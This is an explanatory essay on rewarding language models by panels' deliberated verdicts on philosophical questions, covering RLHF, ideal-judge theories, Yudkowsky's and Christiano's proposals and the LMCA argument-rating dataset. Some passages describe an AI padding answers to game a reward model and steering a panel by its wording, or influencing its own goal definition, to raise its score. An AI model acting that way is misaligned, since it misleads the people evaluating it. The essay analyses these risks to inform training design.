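# Rewarding AI reasoning by people's considered judgments after deliberation

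## What would it mean to reward an AI by people's considered judgments?

Rewarding an AI by people's considered judgments is a proposed way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions that have no answer key, mainly philosophical ones. A considered judgment is one a person holds after adequate time, information and exposure to objections, free of obvious distorting pressure. Developers already train models on human opinion, but mostly on snap judgments, which people give at once or within a few minutes. The proposal would instead reward models based on the judgments people reach after deliberation, which might last days.

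### Training by reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text. It learns from an enormous body of writing and becomes good at continuing a passage plausibly, which is a different skill from answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how a large model at this stage continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

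Part of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, each output receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever gets a high reward. This method doesn't require anyone to spell out how to write a good answer, but a person or an automated system has to score the outputs.

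In mathematics and programming, a computer can judge a model's response. These fields have a ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer or a procedure that yields one. A program compares the model's result with the answer key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this method as rewarding the model only when a check confirms that its response is correct. The rapid recent progress of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, came on tasks of this kind.

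*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible ground truth and no accepted method of resolution, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. Philosophical questions such as whether humans have free will are conceptual. The Riemann hypothesis is unproven, but whether it is true is not a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. Many practical questions mix the two kinds. For example, people can observe how a broiler chicken lives, but observation mostly can't settle what its life is worth.

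### Training on human preferences

When no program can check an answer, developers ask people to judge it. Lambert describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's verdicts and can score many outputs without a person rating each one. Third, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

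The reward model gives each answer a number *r*. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal numbers, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A's number is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until these chances fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for whether A is true or for how long the rater thought about it.

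Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many of these choices express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled view, or formed a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", though the two are equivalent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from rating data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

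That effect is large, but it shows only that the labels depend heavily on which raters one keeps. The remaining raters may have been consistent without thinking very hard, since a person can give the same unexamined answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also grant that quick comparisons probably work well enough when one answer is plainly better. They worry about value-laden and unfamiliar questions, and conceptual questions are usually both.

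Even with better raters, a reward model would still be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what developers want. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer answers, perhaps because length looks like effort. The reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI to pad its answers. The score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving, and may rise even as they get worse. Optimizing a proxy this hard is called over-optimization. Developers limit the damage by penalizing the AI for straying far from its behavior before reinforcement learning, but the penalty doesn't correct the proxy's flaws.

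Over-optimization is harder to notice on conceptual questions. An answer key exposes a wrong proof even if it is padded, but moral philosophy has no answer key, so the only check on a padded essay is the human judgment that the AI is being trained to satisfy. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns of ending up with something highly optimized for the wrong thing and having no way to detect the error.

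### Replacing the snap judgment

The proposal keeps this method but replaces the rater's quick preference with a deliberated verdict. A panel would study an AI's output, read background material, hear objections and talk the matter over before giving its verdict as a rating or choice.

The idea has a direct ancestor in Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They expected direct answers to reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgment, and wanted the training target to include slow, deliberative judgment as well. One could define the aim, they suggested, as the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out to them, all the world's knowledge to hand and as long as they liked to think. Nobody can run that procedure. A panel's two days are at best a cheap approximation to it, and Irving and Askell themselves were unsure that the ideal is well defined for actual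 human beings, a doubt that theories of idealized judgment have to answer. (OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, introduced, is something else: there the model, not the human judge, deliberates, by reasoning through written safety rules before it answers.)

Suppose a developer asks a model for an essay on whether it is wrong to eat animals that would not otherwise have lived. The model writes that it is not wrong, provided the animal lived well and died without pain. It uses the familiar argument that a pig bred for meat exists only because people eat pork, so if the pig's life was good on the whole, the practice was not bad for the pig.

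A rater with two minutes skims the essay. The prose is clear, the tone is fair, the condition about welfare sounds humane, and nothing looks wrong. The rater gives it 8 out of 10.

A panel of twelve people spends two days on the same essay. They read a briefing on how farmed pigs live, and they question an animal scientist and two philosophers who disagree with each other. On the first afternoon, a panellist asks who would have lost anything if the pig had never existed, since there would be no pig to lose it. On the second day, another points out that parents could not excuse harming a child by saying that they had the child only in order to harm it and that it had some good years first. The essay deals with neither point, and the panel gives it a 5.

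The scores could just as well have moved the other way, since an essay that raised both objections on a dense third page might bore the two-minute reader and impress the panel. In either case, the two scores reinforce different habits. Quick scores reward an essay for reading well, while the panel's score also depends on objections that take a day to surface, so repeatedly rewarding a model for high panel scores may train it to anticipate them.

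The panel can judge arguments about eating the pig without settling whether eating it is wrong. Cooper and colleagues argue that arguments are easier and less contentious to assess than conclusions. Their example is an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. The objection is that the theory breaks down when amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection hardly matters against someone who has defended the theory only for finite cases. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, likewise wants philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether the philosophers agree with them, because recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. The essay acknowledges that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well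 and never converge, in which case scoring the reasoning would improve the AIs' essays without bringing anyone closer to an answer about the pig.

### Why anyone would want such a signal

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives the fullest argument against leaving philosophy to people and training AIs only on what is checkable. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He treats philosophy as, among other things, the way people decide how a concept applies to cases their existing practice never covered. AIs will meet many such cases. For example, people have a workable idea of honesty between two people, but it was not designed for an AI that has far more information than the person it is talking to and can predict how that person will react to each phrasing. The AI cannot always ask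 people what to do, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time.

There may also be no objectively correct way to extend the concept. Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. Different value systems give different answers, and so may different ways of refining a single value system. People can still care a great deal that the refining is done the way they would do it. Carlsmith therefore uses the term "human-like philosophy" for the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He leaves open which humans, and expects that some of them would disagree even after reflection.

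Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. Capability means that the AI is good enough at this sort of philosophy, and disposition means that it actually does philosophy this way when it has a decision to make. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, though perhaps later than people would like. Disposition worries him more, since an AI could know exactly how people would extend "honest" to a new case and still extend it differently. An ethics exam would not reveal this, but reward at least acts on what a model does. Rewarding a model by deliberated verdicts would direct it towards something closer to what people endorse on reflection than two-minute ratings can. Those verdicts would still not be ground truth. Carlsmith notes that ethics never supplies the empirical feedback that eventually exposes a bad forecast, and that even a durable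 consensus may be mistaken.

It is debatable how much depends on this. Carlsmith himself thinks an AI needs no subtle philosophy to recognize that the most dangerous things it might do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are wrong, and that a well-behaved AI can often just ask. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that philosophical competence will come with general intelligence, much as evolution produced philosophers without selecting for philosophy. The evidence so far is mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that generally stronger models were also better at rating philosophical critiques, which fits that possibility, but that the extra "thinking" of reasoning models typically did not help. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and that training against an automatic checker levelled off. Its experiments used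 small models and general chat prompts, so they are weak evidence of what the largest systems would pick up in philosophy, but they do count against assuming that skill at checkable problems will carry over to open-ended ones unaided.

### The AI's words among the causes of the verdict

The panel's 5 rests on more information than the rater's 8, but the panel has also spent two days with the AI's text. Suppose the essay had described the pig throughout as having "received" a life. The panel might then have discussed how good a gift this was without asking whether there was anyone to give it to. In that case, the score would have been higher even though the reasoning was no better. Wording can sway a snap judgment too, but deliberation gives it more time to influence people. Deliberation also gives critics more time to counter that influence. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question,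 and the answer probably depends on how the panel works.

An AI steers the deliberation when it influences it in a way that raises the AI's score by some means other than better reasoning. This does not require intent. Irving and Askell point out that an AI trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best. If essays that use the word "received" score a little higher, reinforcement learning will produce more of them, whether or not the model represents the reason. Measurement also favours steering. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) observes that it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true.

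Some designs would give an AI a larger role in the deliberation. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a dialogue about their values, then bases the reward on what they work out. The users reflect before they judge, but an AI chooses the questions they reflect on.

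## Why might judgments made after reflection deserve more weight?

A developer who has both the rater's 8 and the panel's 5 for the pig essay has to decide which one to train on. The panel's extra time alone is a poor reason to prefer its score, since people can spend two days reasoning their way to a bad conclusion. Philosophers who trust reflection have two main reasons. Some think it makes people more likely to be right. Others think that, at least in ethics, a right judgment just means one that people would endorse after enough reflection.

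### Rawls's conditions

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether any reasonable procedure could settle which of two competing interests should give way. He took inductive logic as his model, where philosophers work out rules of evidence from the judgments that careful people already make about evidence. Ethics would need similarly trustworthy judgments, so Rawls first limited whose judgments would count, and then the circumstances in which those people made them.

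A competent judge, for Rawls, has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. He refused to define competence by the conclusions a judge reaches, because he wanted to use those conclusions as evidence. A competent judge's verdict counts as a considered judgment only if it meets seven conditions:

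1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the judgment.
6. Competent judges give the same judgment on similar cases at other times and places.
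7. The judge did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles.

A panel's organizer could meet some of these conditions with a flat fee, anonymous voting and a balanced briefing. Others, such as the demand for certainty, hardly fit philosophical questions. The question of eating animals that would not otherwise have lived is hard, and a panellist who feels certain about it after two days may be the wrong one to listen to. The demand for agreement is stricter still. Rawls imagines a third of the competent judges deciding one way, a third the other way, and a third saying they don't know. He would discard all of those judgments, and many panels on contested moral questions would probably split in much the same way.

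Rawls excluded judgments made by applying a principle because he wanted to find principles that would reproduce considered judgments case by case, and a judgment derived from a principle can't test that principle. Training could become circular in the same way. If panellists mark essays by checking them against utilitarianism, the model learns to write utilitarian essays, and the panel's approval of those essays is no evidence for utilitarianism.

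Rawls also let principles correct judgments. People often blame others for traits they could not have changed by choice, but when someone points out the rule against this, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the blame. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls put this back-and-forth at the centre of his method and called its end point reflective equilibrium. He also shortened the list of conditions for a considered judgment, setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and otherwise presuming only that the judge has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. In Rawls's later usage, then, considered judgments are what reflection starts from, and a deliberated verdict that has survived two days of objections is closer to the result he hoped reflection would reach.

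R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of resting ethics on people's intuitions. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil replies that Rawls relies only on judgments on which competent judges agree, and that any justification must appeal to moral agreement at some point. This is a fair defence of Rawls, but it is little help to a panel when competent people disagree on the question. In *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Alican (2017) finds Rawls's results more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed. A developer who recruits the panel and writes its briefing could make the same mistake.

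### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

Rawls filtered judgments that people actually make, while other philosophers have asked what a better-placed judge would say. An early example is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists among the standpoints philosophers have proposed for assessing moral rules.

Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact, is impartial, consistent and free of distorting emotions, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth excluded moral facts because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of someone who already knew which acts were right.

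Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), applied a similar test to a person's own desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moment. For example, someone who wants to be a surgeon only because it would impress a parent may find that the wish fades as they keep picturing the working week. Brandt excluded praise, punishment, evaluative language and the prestige of whoever supplies the facts, so that any change in the desire would come from the information alone. No panel could meet that standard, because people who discuss pigs for two days will use words like "cruel", and some of them will have more prestige than others.

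In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treats the ideal judge as an adviser to the actual person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and for Railton this is what makes clear fluids good for him. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual self, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. An informed Lonnie doesn't need a doctor's opinion, but he would want the actual Lonnie to get one.

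### Evidence of the answer, or the answer itself

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that idealization can play very different roles in these theories, even though they look alike, and that both critics and defenders have missed this. The difference between evidential and constitutive readings matters a great deal for training. On an evidential reading, reflection helps people find a truth that is independent of us, while on a constitutive reading, what people would endorse after suitable reflection is itself the standard. Firth, Brandt and Railton offer constitutive accounts. Rawls in 1951 wrote mostly in evidential terms, describing considered judgments as the ones most likely to be correct.

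On the evidential reading, the weight a judgment deserves depends on how well it distinguishes bad arguments from good ones. Suppose deliberating panels reject 80% of bad arguments and 40% of good ones. A panel's rejection then doubles the odds that an argument is bad. If quick raters reject 60% of bad arguments and 50% of good ones, their rejection raises the odds by only a fifth, so the panel's verdict deserves more weight. Nobody can measure these percentages in philosophy, because that would require a list of arguments already known to be good or bad. Researchers can measure them in fields where the correct answers are known and hope that they are similar in philosophy.

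Suppose the panel's 5 is wrong because the pig essay's argument is sound. On the evidential reading, the panel has made an ordinary mistake, and the reward trains the model away from good reasoning, as a misprint in an answer key would. On the constitutive reading, the panel is wrong only if people would reach a different conclusion under better conditions, for example if they were less tired or had a fact the panel missed. If ideal reflection would also lead to a 5, then the 5 is correct.

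Suppose instead that the same panel reconvenes a month later and gives the essay a 7. Someone who treats the verdicts as evidence of the essay's quality will see the difference as noise and average over more sessions. But if the verdicts set the standard for quality, we have to ask whether one session met the conditions better than the other. If neither did, the panel may have no settled view, and averaging would produce a 6 that it never endorsed.

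The two readings differ most when a panel is divided. If half the panel gives a 2 and half an 8, the evidential reading implies that somebody is mistaken, so the developer should find out who was better informed or recruit more people. On the constitutive reading, there may be no mistake, because each score may be right by the standard of the people who gave it. The developer must then choose whose standard to train on, which Carlsmith likens to deciding whom an AI should be aligned to. Reinforcement learning still requires a number as the reward, and the evidential reading supports using the average, with less confidence in it, while the constitutive reading may support giving no reward on that question.

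### Two proposals for an ideal judge inside an AI

Writers on AI took up the idea of idealized judgment well before language models. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was asking what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B. The proposal is that an AI should work out humanity's volition in a similar way, by modelling what people would want under several changes:

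- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** With another week to think, someone with an elaborate plan for getting a banana would see a simpler one and prefer it.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition leaves out the killing.
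- **They had grown up farther together.** The model includes people's influence on each other, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act where the extrapolated wishes converge. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%. People's wishes about which of their desires should count would also shape the extrapolation.

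Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI cautious. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. As these grow, the AI should become reluctant to push for any particular outcome, though it should still heed a warning. If what people would want is too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky was revising the plan as he wrote, and he ends up suggesting that the essay's rules about agreement and influence may not suit the initial design. He meant the procedure as a starting point, whose first task would be to find out what procedure people would prefer.

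He mostly treats judgment after reflection as what makes an answer right. He proposes to take the reply he would give under such conditions and "call it the right answer". But he adds that if some moral argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would produce that argument too.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that picks out its goal, without stating the goal itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* discusses the proposal as a response to the lack of agreement about what "human values" are. The proposal defines a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specifies a simulated environment in which that person could reflect for centuries with enormous computing power. Whatever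 the person finally returns is the definition of utility, the quantity that the AI is to maximize. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI reasons about what it would return, much as a mathematician can reason about a number that nobody has calculated.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano also treats utility as his own judgment after idealized reflection, and he is not convinced that people must settle the theory of rational choice before handing such work to an AI. He claimed only that the 2012 scheme was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not that it was an adequate solution to controlling AI. Predicting centuries of thought may be infeasible. Also, if the simulated person consults or models the AI while reflecting, the AI's behavior could influence the definition of its own goal, for instance by making it easier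 to satisfy. An AI could influence a panel in a much more ordinary way, through the essay the panel reads.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Several philosophers doubt that the idea of an ideal judge is coherent. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), points out that a person must take in each fact in some form. A column of figures, a photograph and a story can convey the same fact but lead that person to want different things, and none of these forms is the ideally vivid one.

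David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that some lives can't be known without living them, and that knowing one can prevent someone from knowing another. Part of an Amish life, for example, may be not knowing what the alternatives are like, so someone who remembers several other lives can't experience it as an Amish person does. An ideal judge might avoid this problem by living each life, forgetting it, and recovering all the memories at the end, but it is unclear that anyone could take in so many memories at once and still compare the lives sensibly. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the wishes of a being who could absorb all this should settle what is good for me, since its character would be very different from mine.

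The best reply is to drop the requirement of full information and compare judgments one correction at a time. Lonnie only needs to know about the milk, and once he does, he will see for himself why the advice was good. The same goes for a panellist who changes her mind when someone points out that a pig that never existed would have lost nothing. In Yudkowsky's terms, these corrections cover a short distance. Rosati's question has little force against them, because the person who receives a correction can accept or reject it. Velleman's point still applies, because even a single fact has to reach the panel in some form, so somebody has to write the briefing.

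### Which reflection, and who decides?

Carlsmith raised a different problem in an earlier essay on idealized values. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and the enhanced version can't explain its preference to him. He would agree with it if he went through the same enhancement, but that doesn't show whether the enhanced version has understood something or gone astray. A less extreme case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, which raises the question of whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it.

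He considers three ways to choose the right idealization. One could specify it without consulting the person's attitudes, perhaps as full information, but information alone doesn't determine how to weigh a simple theory against a persistent intuition. One could let the person choose, but people have conflicting views about how to reflect, and those views can also be mistaken. Or one could use the procedure the person would choose after idealization, but this is circular, and even a brainwashed person may sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

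The most useful answer, also from Carlsmith, is to accept some indeterminacy. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats after reflection, however much those versions differ about the light patterns. So a panel's procedure can improve on a two-minute rating even if no procedure is best. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, in ways that change with context, and that those affected should negotiate standards suited to each AI's role. On this approach, the people affected would choose among the remaining procedures by agreeing on a panel's rules of deliberation before anyone sees a verdict. Their agreement would make the choice fairer, but it would not show that the chosen procedure is the correct one.

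Lukas Gloor objects that even after someone has chosen a procedure for reflection, the right answers may never stand out, however much information they gather. They may have to keep making difficult judgment calls without any guarantee of doing it properly. A panel, for instance, has to decide which expert to hear first and when an objection has been answered. Gloor also distinguishes uncertainty about a question that has an answer from indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two may feel the same, but more facts won't necessarily end indecision. Someone with firm values also has something to lose by deferring to an open-ended process.

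One response, which Gloor allows, is to use conservative procedures that people can be fairly confident won't overturn convictions they want to keep. An organizer can also test a panel's judgment calls by giving the same essay to several panels and changing the order of the experts, then put more weight on verdicts that stay the same. This costs more and won't catch a bias that all the panels share, but it shows which choices affected the result.

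In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith disputes the evidential case for reflection, arguing that reflecting on a belief uses further mental processes that may be as unreliable as the ones that produced it. He draws on experiments such as Nisbett and Wilson's from the 1970s, in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that its position had influenced them. Further introspection might have made them more confident in their explanation without making it more accurate.

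This is a serious objection to solitary reflection, and experiments are needed to show how much people's philosophical judgments improve when they think again. The objection is weaker against a panel that supplies outside checks. A second shopper who notices that all the stockings are identical can correct the first without any introspection. On the evidential reading, then, the case for the panel rests mostly on new facts and other people's objections, and the case for two days of quiet thought alone is much weaker.

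### What a weekend can supply

A model can learn only from the scores that real people give. The table compares some of the ideal conditions with what twelve people could do in two days.

| Ideal condition | A weekend panel |
|---|---|
| Knows every relevant fact | Reads a briefing that somebody selected |
| Imagines every interest vividly | Hears from people, but can only guess what farm life is like for a pig |
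| Has no stake in the answer | Probably includes people who eat pork |
| Considers every objection | Hears those that the panel and a few experts think of |
| Gives the same judgment at other times | Usually meets once |

To be worth using, the panel has to judge better than the two-minute rater, but it doesn't have to match the ideal. It plausibly did better on the pig essay, since it found two objections that the rater missed. But meeting one more condition of the ideal doesn't guarantee a better verdict. More facts from a one-sided briefing can leave people further from what they would think after hearing both sides, and a panel that feels certain, as Rawls required, may feel that way only because it stopped looking for objections.

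Reinforcement learning also makes the remaining gap more important, because an essay with a flaw that people would have noticed only on the third day can earn the same reward as a sound essay.

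## How can deliberated verdicts be turned into a training signal?

Reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of outputs, but a panel that spends two days on each essay can score only a handful. A developer would train a reward model on the panel's verdicts and use it to score everything else. Before that, someone has to decide what the panel scores, who sits on it, what its members read, how long they have, when they vote and how to combine their votes.

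### What the panel scores

A panel could score an essay's conclusion, the argument for it, or an objection to that argument. Scoring conclusions would mostly teach the model to agree with the panel. The closest existing case, Cooper and colleagues' Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset of philosophical arguments, contains scores for objections.

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, which may be one sentence or a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it. A rater scores the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. For example, the objection that nobody would have lost anything if the pig had never existed attacks a claim the pig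 essay depends on, so its centrality is close to 1 and a panel would mostly argue about its strength. A correct objection to the essay's figure for pigs' lifespan would have high strength but almost no centrality. The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is in the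 second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The three raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. They didn't need a view on whom Bertie should marry to score either critique.

A developer could reward a model for writing critiques that score well, or for writing essays whose best critiques score badly. Under the second rule, a model could score well by writing an essay with few claims for critics to attack, so the panel would still have to judge whether the essay was worth reading.

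### Running the panel

Six specialists contributed ratings to the first version of LMCA, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated almost everything. Specialists are a sensible choice for judging whether a critique refutes an argument, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to speak for other people's values. A broader panel should probably judge questions such as how much a pig's suffering matters.

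LMCA's raters see the position and the critique but not who wrote the critique, though they can often guess when a language model did. They had more trouble agreeing on how much background knowledge to use. For example, one position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that view intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong, but a rater who takes into account the known objections to the view will give a lower score. A panel's briefing would determine which objections count as known, so whoever writes it has some control over the score. Deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after discussion, give everyone the same balanced briefing.

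Panellists should score an essay privately before they discuss it, and again afterwards. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, LMCA keeps both scores so that users can see how much discussion changed each rater's judgment. Without the first score, a developer couldn't tell whether the panel had agreed from the start or been persuaded by a confident member.

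The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to average them. This assumes that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's, and it gives extra influence to panellists who use only the ends of the scale. If panellists rank several essays instead, a ranked-choice rule reduces both problems, but the ranking doesn't show whether the winner was good or just the best of a poor batch. Under either rule, the developer can record how divided the panel was and give divided verdicts less weight when training the reward model.

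### The LMCA rating test

Cooper and colleagues tested how discussion changes such ratings. Four raters scored all 52 critiques in a test set, and two others scored part of it, without seeing each other's scores. They then met twice, for 7 to 8 hours in total, and continued some discussions in writing. They were instructed not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

To compare two ratings of a critique, Cooper and colleagues take the gap on each scale and add the gaps up with these weights:

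distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Here "overall" is the gap between the two overall scores, and the other terms are defined the same way. If the critique is too unclear to interpret, only the gaps in clarity and in overall score are counted, with equal weight. The table gives average distances from the group's final average, with a range where raters differed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was the best AI judge at the time.

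| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six raters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Most of these disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Some were more substantive, such as disagreements over whether a line of argument basically worked. Large gaps in correctness scores were often due only to careless estimates of how many of a critique's claims were true. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on the critique's strength, which supports the decision to score arguments.

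Three large disagreements remained. In the first, raters interpreted a text differently and still found each other's interpretations implausible. The second was about a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs, since both people live with the same constraint. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling raters found the comparison. The third was about a proposal to give every residential district the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken the loss of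 that choice into account.

A longer meeting might settle disagreements about how to read a text, but it is less clear what would settle disagreements about how compelling a comparison feels. Many arguments about eating pigs depend on such comparisons.

The distances measure agreement, so they can't show that the raters became more accurate. They are measured from the average of the raters' own final scores, and anything that makes the raters agree will shrink them. Suppose four raters give a critique 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the last rater persuades the others to give 0.8. Their average distance from the final score falls from 0.3 to zero, even if the right score was 0.5. The instruction about changing scores works against this, and the remaining disagreements suggest that the raters took it seriously. But the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept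 that other raters might have produced different results. Having a second panel score the same critiques independently would be a better test.

One of their comparisons suffers less from this problem. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings and could see the best AI judges' verdicts as she did so. Her distance from the group's later average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, which is most of the way to where the raters ended up after discussion. The AI verdicts seemed to help much less than the second look itself. Cooper is only one rater, and she may have pulled the group's average towards her revised scores during the discussion. If the result holds for other people, a second look gives a developer much of the benefit of a meeting with far less effort.

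### What a verdict costs

Seven hours of meetings with four raters take 28 person-hours, and eight hours with six raters take 48. Spread over 52 critiques, these totals come to roughly 30 to 55 person-minutes of discussion per critique, not counting the written exchanges. A first rating of a short critique takes each rater 5 to 15 minutes, so with four raters a discussed verdict takes about 50 to 100 person-minutes in total.

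Reward models need a lot of verdicts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 comparisons to train chatbots on a task as narrow as giving shopping advice. At LMCA's rate, 10,000 discussed verdicts would take five to nine people working full-time for a year, which a large AI company could afford. If twelve people spent two eight-hour days on each of 10,000 essays, the total would be 1.9 million hours, or more than a thousand people working for a year, so panels that long can score only a small sample.

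In LMCA, raters usually discuss a critique only when their scores are far apart. This avoids most meetings, but it misses mistakes that the raters share.

### Extending a few verdicts with a reward model

In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described an attempt to train an AI judge on LMCA's ratings. The judge is Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reads a position and a critique, then assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating, so the penalty is smaller for near misses than for large errors. The experts only need to give a score, which is much faster than writing out their reasoning.

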